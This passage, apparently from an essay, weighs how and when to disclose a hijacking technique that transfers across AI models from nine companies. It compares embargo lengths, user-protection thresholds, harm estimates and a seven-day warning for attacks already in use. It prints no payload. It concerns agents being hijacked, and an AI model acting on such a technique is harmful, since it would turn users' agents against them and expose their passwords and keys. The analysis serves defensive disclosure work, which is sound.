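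Waiting for the next model doesn't work for a technique that transfers between models, because nine companies each have their own release schedule and one of them will always be selling a vulnerable model. The technique also stays useful to attackers for longer, so they are more likely to find it themselves. If the danger lasts 180 days, immediate publication is better than silence only if at least 80% of users can protect themselves. That threshold falls to about 60% if the danger lasts 360 days.

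A lower threshold doesn't make immediate publication safe, because the total losses are much larger. A fixed date gives each company some time to build a filter. Ninety days is a reasonable choice, mainly because companies already plan for it, but no evidence shows it is better than 60 or 120. The payload needs stricter treatment than the technique, since the payload might still work on several companies' models after that date.

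The malware comparison fits best when a technique is already in use, because at least some attackers have the payload. Publication would still spread the technique to criminals who don't have it. The simple calculation ignores this and treats the secret as already lost, so it favors publication as soon as any user could protect themselves. Suppose the current attackers would cause only a tenth of the 810,000 units of harm that would follow from full publication. Silence would then lead to 81,000 units of harm, and immediate publication would be better only if more than 90% of users could protect themselves.

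A warning is still urgent. If half of the users can protect themselves, a warning is better than silence as long as the chance that it gives the technique away to everyone else is below about 11%. A sensible upper limit for issuing it is seven days, which is what Project Zero and Anthropic allow for software flaws under attack. The warning should tell users how to check whether someone has already hijacked their agent, and which passwords and keys to replace. It will also alert the attackers, who may use the technique as widely as they can before it stops working. The model's maker should therefore have the payload before the warning goes out, so that it can at least block exact copies the same day.
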